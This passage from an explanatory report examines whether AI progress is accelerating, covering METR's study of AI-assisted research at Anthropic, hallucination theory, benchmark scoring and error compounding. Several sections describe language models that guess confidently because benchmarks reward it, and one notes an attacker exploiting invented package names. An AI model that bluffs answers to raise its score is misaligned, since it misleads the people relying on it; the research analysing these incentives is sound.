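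Using more computation per answer has a similar limit, and the company pays for it again every time someone uses the model. The biggest recent increase has been in the companies' internal use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't continue for long, because a share can't exceed 100%.

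### The S-curve argument

Any input that grows quickly from a small base and then meets a limit will follow an S-curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the whole trend might be following one. They took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted two alternatives to the exponential.

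The first was a simple S-curve. The fit put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. Its squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured the error in working time, whereas METR had used the logarithm of working time. In working time, a miss of 20 minutes counts the same for GPT-5, with a horizon of hours, as for GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, so the result depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

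Their second model multiplied the capability of the underlying language model by a boost from reasoning, and each followed its own S-curve. The inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the underlying model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second model's projections were similar to the exponential's until about July 2026, then levelled off unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

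Results from the next models soon ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. METR's horizons for the models released on either side of that date were about two hours and three and a half hours, so the ceiling could not be much above seven hours. METR's later estimates were well above that, at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, although the interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide for that estimate alone to rule out the curve.

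The two-part model predicted no slowdown before July 2026, so earlier releases that kept to the exponential trend do not refute it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) was therefore unfair to the model when it described such releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, on the day the preprint came out, as "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The model's actual problem is that both projections were probably too low. METR's original line, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, passes through only about four hours in July 2026, and the best models had exceeded that by the spring. No plateau has appeared since, although METR's scale has been unreliable above 16 hours.

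Trend forecasters reply more generally that one S-curve can take over from another, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues partly agree. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as each component levels off, and flattens after the last one. A steady trend therefore needs new curves to start as fast as old ones finish. In the invented example below, each innovation eventually multiplies the length of task an agent can do by eight, following an S-curve on a logarithmic scale. In one column an innovation arrives every year, and in the other none arrives after the third.

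| Months elapsed | A new innovation every year (hours) | None after the third (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 |
| 30 | 181 | 180 |
| 36 | 512 | 464 |
| 42 | 1,448 | 509 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 512 |

So the forecasters' reply is mathematically sound, but it also means a long straight line gives very little warning before it ends. In the example, the two columns are almost identical six months before growth nearly stops.

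The record so far favors the forecasters. Larger models and more data drove the early growth, reasoning took over in late 2024, and the doubling time got shorter. But that is only one case of a new driver successfully replacing an old one, and it happened while staff and compute were growing several-fold a year. The supply of innovations may depend on a research effort that cannot keep growing at that rate with people alone, so the trend's future depends heavily on whether AI can do the research.

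### METR's study of Anthropic

Early evidence of how much AI helps with research came mostly from users' own estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, calculated that eight times as much code would still mean researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

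METR's study of 5 November 2026 had much better data. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the study at length, they interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on agents.

The main result rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure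 were 1.3 or 3. METR had expected diminishing returns to make such a speed-up unlikely, and its team still disagreed about how to read the evidence.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but didn't explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI. On that estimate, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

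Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that the staff survey provided little evidence. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

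METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back within 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in the conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable motive, but it means readers must rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. The public evidence for the rise in benchmark scores is stronger.

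### More spending or better AI

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes two complaints from skeptics of the study. Some said the redactions left it lacking rigor. Others observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

The point about spending can be right without contradicting METR. The arithmetic above suggests that compute probably accounts for more than half of the ordinary growth in capability. But METR's claim is about the change in pace, which training compute growing at a constant rate doesn't explain.

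But AI help costs money too, because a company has to run the agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one extra ECI point helps AI research as much as running 16% to 35% more agents. At that rate, a 100-fold increase like the one OpenAI reported is equivalent to between 15 and 31 points, or one to two years of progress. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates are old and the increase started from a low base, but it suggests that much of the recent help could have come from running far more agents rather than better ones. METR's 80% doesn't separate the two. The difference matters for forecasts because only better models can add to the next round of research without the company spending more to run them.

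OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with a general acceleration. Its version of the ECI has been rising at 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than Epoch's, even though OpenAI also relies heavily on its agents. Anthropic may have started from further behind. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, since an unusually slow period before October 2025 would inflate the ratio. After Mythos Preview was announced, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and might just have caught up. His proposed test was whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate, and METR measured three hours and six minutes.

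Anthropic has very probably sped up, and AI help is probably one of the reasons. The evidence that the whole industry has sped up to the same extent is much weaker.

### When feedback would sustain itself

AI can speed up progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up while staff, compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. Their condition for it uses the product of three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

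(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. The resulting models are better and do more research, which improves the algorithms again. If the second improvement is larger than 1%, each round adds more than the last and progress accelerates by itself. If it is smaller, the effect dies away.

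They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5, with capability measured in ECI points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if the middle term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

Direct evidence on that term is scarce, so they estimated it from what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They also consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they concluded that feedback was not yet strong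 enough.

At nine percent, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so an initial gain of 1 comes back as 0.56, then as 0.32, and so on, adding up to about 2.3. In this model, feedback well below the threshold can eventually more than double the pace of progress while the other inputs keep growing. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with the economists' conclusion and doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

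The main weakness of the 9% figure is that it averages over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising, so the latest models could be adding more per point than the average suggests. They also describe a second way to estimate the return, which is to multiply the value of an extra ECI point in agents by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. With the estimates they cite, that share would have to reach at least half to meet the condition. No company publishes its share, but it is probably still well below half.

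Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. AI helps more with some parts of model development than others, and the gains there can run out. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, even perfect optimization can only double its efficiency. Progress then depends on the parts that AI hasn't sped up.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than broadly. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, as are solutions to many problems in mathematics and programming, so AI could get rapidly better at these tasks while improving more slowly at work that is hard to score. The data fit this so far. Epoch found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. Many of the errors that skeptics point to could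 persist even if narrow capabilities accelerate steeply.

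## Why language models keep making mistakes

How long a type of error is likely to persist depends on its cause. A language model can state a falsehood because it never learned the truth. It can have the information it needs but make a mistake at one step of a long chain of reasoning. It can fail because a problem is unlike anything in its training. It can also misjudge its chance of being right and give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Engineers have had much more success with some of these problems than with others, though skeptics often cite them all as signs of a single limit.

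Misjudged confidence probably does the most practical damage, because it hides the other errors. If a model reliably flagged its guesses, people could check those and trust the rest.

### Facts the model never learned

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

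Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, which companies train further before release. The researchers show that a base model would produce errors even if its training text contained none.

They first turn the model into a judge of statements. The judge sees a mixture of half true statements and half random falsehoods, and it accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. It can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a noticeable probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a truth, the model gives that truth too little probability, and the missing probability has to go somewhere else. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths (a person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones), so most of it goes to falsehoods. Both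 kinds of mistake therefore show up in what the model writes:

error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − small corrections

The 2 is there because true and false statements each make up only half of the judge's test. One correction is the ratio of true statements to false ones. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero.

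A base model will make errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that never saw a person's birthday can't pick it out from the other dates.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw, and a base model should get at least about that share wrong. The model may well have memorized the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how many other facts are missing. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it.

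Two of the researchers had proved a narrower version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later paper limits the claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Further training could teach a language model to abstain in the same way, so the mathematics doesn't explain why finished products still make things up.

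### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame these mistakes on the way developers grade their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up details.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t.

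| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to guess | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each right answer earns a point, each wrong answer loses one, and abstentions score zero, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

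Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in a follow-up published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so adopting it would have lowered a company's position on the usual leaderboards. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and graded by that rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every error penalty they tried.

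Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

This is good evidence that late-2025 models misjudged how likely they were to be right, and that ordinary benchmarks gave companies little reason to fix the problem. It's weaker evidence that changing the benchmarks would fix it, since nobody in the study trained a model under the new scoring. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper, and blaming the industry's tests is convenient for a company whose products hallucinate, though the arithmetic is correct.

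### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic result, proving that no language model can be free of hallucination if it has to answer every kind of question. Skeptics who believe that error rates are approaching a minimum above zero might hope that this theorem establishes that minimum.

The proof uses an old technique called diagonalization. It numbers the language models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers all earlier models would give to it, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

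The correct answers in this argument are chosen only to contradict the models, unlike the answers to questions about birthdays or tax law. The only fact about language models that the proof uses is that a computer can run them, so it applies equally to any other program that has to learn every possible rule from examples.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, and a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. Their work also doesn't account for mistakes on problems within a model's computing power, which include most of the mistakes people complain about. Their more practical examples are tasks that need too much computation, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which produces over a billion entries when n = 30.

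Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. A model can fail on infinitely many questions while the chance that anyone asks one of them is tiny. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but few users would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with good enough data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. But they don't show that companies have enough data, or could afford it.

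Neither theorem quantifies the minimum error rate. For factual questions, the practical limit is how many a model has to leave unanswered to keep its errors rare. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable because models can decline to answer.

### Slips in reasoning

Language models make some errors even when they aren't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other models did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Models receive text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one, which shows that a better method can eliminate this kind of error.

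Writing out the steps also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, though, and LeCun has argued that such errors multiply as an answer gets longer. They do less damage when they are caught early. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, points out in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that rapid, clear feedback stops small errors from compounding in fields such as coding and weather forecasting. When a coding agent makes a mistake, a test will often fail within seconds, and the agent can try again.

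### The structural argument

Marcus thinks these failures have a deeper cause, which engineers can't remove by fixing one error at a time. He argues that language models lack a stable model of the world, meaning an internal account of how things are that stays the same however someone words the question. If they had one, they wouldn't fail at easy variants of problems they can already solve. From these failures, he infers that they solved the original problems because those resembled their training data. If he is right, more training would make more problems familiar without making the models better at unfamiliar ones.

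According to R&D World, Marcus dates his first warning about such failures to 1998. His examples in an October 2025 lecture included systems that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three, though current systems may no longer make these mistakes. LeCun reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that text is too poor a source of knowledge about the physical world. All of these skeptics reject the belief that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, also quoted in The Korea Times, summarize as "Scale is all you need".

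*PhantomBench* (2026) offers more systematic evidence by asking models about terms and entities that don't exist. Six small open models treated a nonexistent concept as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but answered wrongly only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So these models will sometimes explain something they would say doesn't exist if asked directly, which is hard to reconcile with a stable model of the world.

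A less drastic explanation is that models tend to answer because they are trained on ordinary text, where asking what something means implies that it exists and the question usually gets an answer. The rates also ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. A tenfold difference between models of broadly the same design suggests that training has a large effect. But the models that were best at declining to explain imaginary concepts also tended to decline real ones more often, so some of their reliability came from general caution rather than better knowledge.

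Marcus would replace the single large model with a hybrid of specialized parts, because he thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways. AI companies have already moved some way towards this, with agents that can run code, search the web or submit a proof to Lean instead of relying on text prediction alone. So even if Marcus is right about what a language model can't do by itself, the agents that companies now sell may have different limits.

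### When the named failures go away

Trend forecasters reply that later models keep overcoming such failures. Brockman told an interviewer about an OpenAI engineer who couldn't get one model to do low-level systems engineering. A later version took his design document, built the system, added monitoring and improved its speed until it matched what he had wanted. The ARC-AGI tests are better evidence than this anecdote because an independent foundation, ARC Prize, runs them and designed them around problems that are easy for people but unfamiliar to AI.

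Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The reported AI score was 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive environments with no instructions. An agent has to discover by trial what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI score at release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

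The September figure comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. This harness gives the fairest comparison between models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text a model has in view. So more than a third of the points were missing under the standard harness because of how the system managed that text. Skeptics can call the second harness special help, but a customer would presumably want the version that works better.

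These scores refute the strongest structural claim, that systems built on language models can't solve simple problems of an unfamiliar kind. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that models fail at each new kind of problem until developers have had time to work on it. In March 2026, ten months after scores on ARC-AGI-2 began to rise, the best system still scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. If solving the grid puzzles had required a general ability to cope with novelty, systems that solved them should have scored higher on ARC-AGI-3.

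The low starting score isn't quite as damaging as it looks, because designers of such tests choose tasks that current models fail. Any new test made this way will start near zero, however capable the models are, as long as the designers can still find some task that people do easily and AI doesn't. How long the designers had to search would be more informative. If each new version took more effort, the range of tasks unfamiliar to models would be shrinking. If suitable tasks remained as easy to find as ever, Marcus would have a strong case even if models scored 100% on every published test.

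The weaker claim also gives less reason to expect progress to slow. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. A limit that developers can overcome within months of discovering it is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the current model, but it wouldn't change the long-term rate of progress much.

### Are factual errors becoming rarer?

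Published rates of factual error in 2026 range from about 2% to over 80%, mostly because the tests involve different tasks. A blog post, *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate*, reports that the best model in May 2026 added unsupported claims 1.8% of the time on a test by the company Vectara, in which models summarize a document they are given. Recalling obscure facts is much harder, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has the most useful recent figures on it.

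This benchmark asks factual questions about business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so it uses the penalty of 1 from the scoring example. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and cases where the model declined. A rate of 80% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 80% of all the questions.

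The highest net score on the original questions rose from 33 in March 2026 to 44 in September. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on the harder set by 1 November. The published scores allow a rough breakdown per hundred questions.

| Model and date of results | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
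|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | original | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | original | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | harder | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | harder | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Models' ability to answer questions correctly has improved separately from their tendency to decline when they would otherwise get the answer wrong. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than the models released in spring, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of declining. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors. The number of wrong answers from leading models hardly fell between March and September, and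 then one company reduced it drastically.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate at 28%. A year later, Google's Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Kalai and colleagues would expect such a drop if a developer began to care about a score that penalizes guessing, although nobody outside Google knows whether that was the reason. The drop is also strong evidence against the idea that misplaced confidence is a fixed property of language models.

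A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the net score is the better guide. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Not every kind of factual error is becoming less common. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for somebody to install it. The study collected about 40,000 responses from each of five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned didn't exist, depending on the model. In a comparable study of 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, so the best result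 hadn't improved in two years.

Most of the five models were cheaper or older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. The ranking also depended on what the researchers counted. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

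Skeptics who expect error rates to fall and then flatten can cite the package results, but the Omniscience scores show no flattening so far. One year of data is too little to rule out a floor, especially since the largest improvement came from a single company's latest models. Carbon had a low error rate, but it left about 37 of every hundred questions without a full answer. That tradeoff suits a user who can look the answer up elsewhere, but an agent in the middle of a long task may need the missing fact before it can continue.

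## How small errors add up over long tasks

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a single wrong step ruins the task, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks, and almost no 1,000-step tasks. Skeptics use this arithmetic to argue that language models can't be trusted with long work, but trend forecasters can also use it to explain why the length of tasks agents complete has grown so fast.

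### LeCun's formula

LeCun put the pessimistic version on a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. He defined e as the probability that any token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Each extra token multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 1 − e, so that probability falls exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still showing the formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025, with the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He has also conceded, in posts that 基素 copied into the notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

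The formula works for the steps of an agent's task as well as for tokens. In that case e is the per-step error rate, the chance that the agent makes an unrecovered mistake at any one step. To find the longest task the agent completes with probability q, set (1 − e)^n equal to q and take logarithms, which gives n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e). For small e, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

n ≈ ln(1/q) / e

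| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step can complete a 69-step task about half the time, but it can complete only a one-step task 99% of the time.

### The same formula as an argument for fast progress

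The table also shows that halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, at every success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can lead to large gains in task length. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step would barely improve on a benchmark of single steps, but it can now do tasks twice as long. If its error rate halves every four months for two years, its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.98%, while the length of the tasks it completes half the time grows from 69 steps to about 4,400. A chart of its accuracy would appear to level off over those two years, even though task length kept doubling.

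LeCun's concession that training can shrink e supports most of the forecasters' case, though they also need e to keep falling. He is right that the chance of success falls toward zero as a task gets longer if e stays fixed, but the same is true for a person who makes any uncorrected mistakes, and nobody needs to complete an infinitely long task.

The formula also implies that if error rates are approaching a floor, as skeptics claim, there is a limit to how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate. For example, if the error rate per step can't go below one in 10,000, the 50% horizon can't go above about 6,900 steps, and the 99% horizon can't go above 100.

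### An experiment with very easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task when they already know what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result, but the models' error rate at the start was far lower. Larger models lasted many more turns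 than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each step.

The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task. Most of the difficulty was in keeping track of the total while doing both. A system that fails a long, simple task may therefore still understand it.

In another test, the researchers gave leading models all the words at once, let most of these models reason at length, and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The formula converts these lengths into error rates per step.

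| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so they would be hard to tell apart that way. On the long version, GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The implied rates reflect only the errors that remained in the final answer, since a reasoning model can correct a mistake before it answers.

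Adding up a list is an artificial task, and an agent with access to a computer would write a program to do it. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The models tested are also from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that small differences in accuracy can produce very large differences in the length of task a model can complete, as the formula predicts.

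### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model never recovers from an error (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). Each assumption can fail, and the failures don't all support the same side of the debate.

In the running-total experiment, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This could have been partly because models handle long texts less well than short ones. To separate this from other causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns, sometimes making every answer correct and sometimes making a chosen share wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely the model was to give another, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible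 explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and another wrong sum best fits a text full of them.

Making the models larger fixed only half of the problem. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record of earlier turns was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Telling models to recheck their work at each turn didn't reliably help either, because the rechecking filled up the space available for text and reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Hiding older turns worked better, but that is only possible when the task no longer depends on them.

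The best remedy was training models to reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation, or that the models weren't referring back to their earlier answers. Since the leading models now reason this way, self-conditioning in its simplest form is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2024.

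Self-conditioning may persist in messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of agents' failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because it is often unclear in such tasks which step was wrong.

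*LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models write out long procedures, also found that accuracy generally fell faster than results on shorter outputs would predict if the error rate were constant, although Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two of the tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. If an answer can drift only so far from the truth before it becomes unacceptable, each small error leaves less room for the next one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early errors that a model can't take back as an open problem, and proposes training models to correct their text one segment at a time.

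LeCun's formula is therefore too optimistic for a model whose mistakes make further mistakes likelier.

### Mistakes that do no lasting damage

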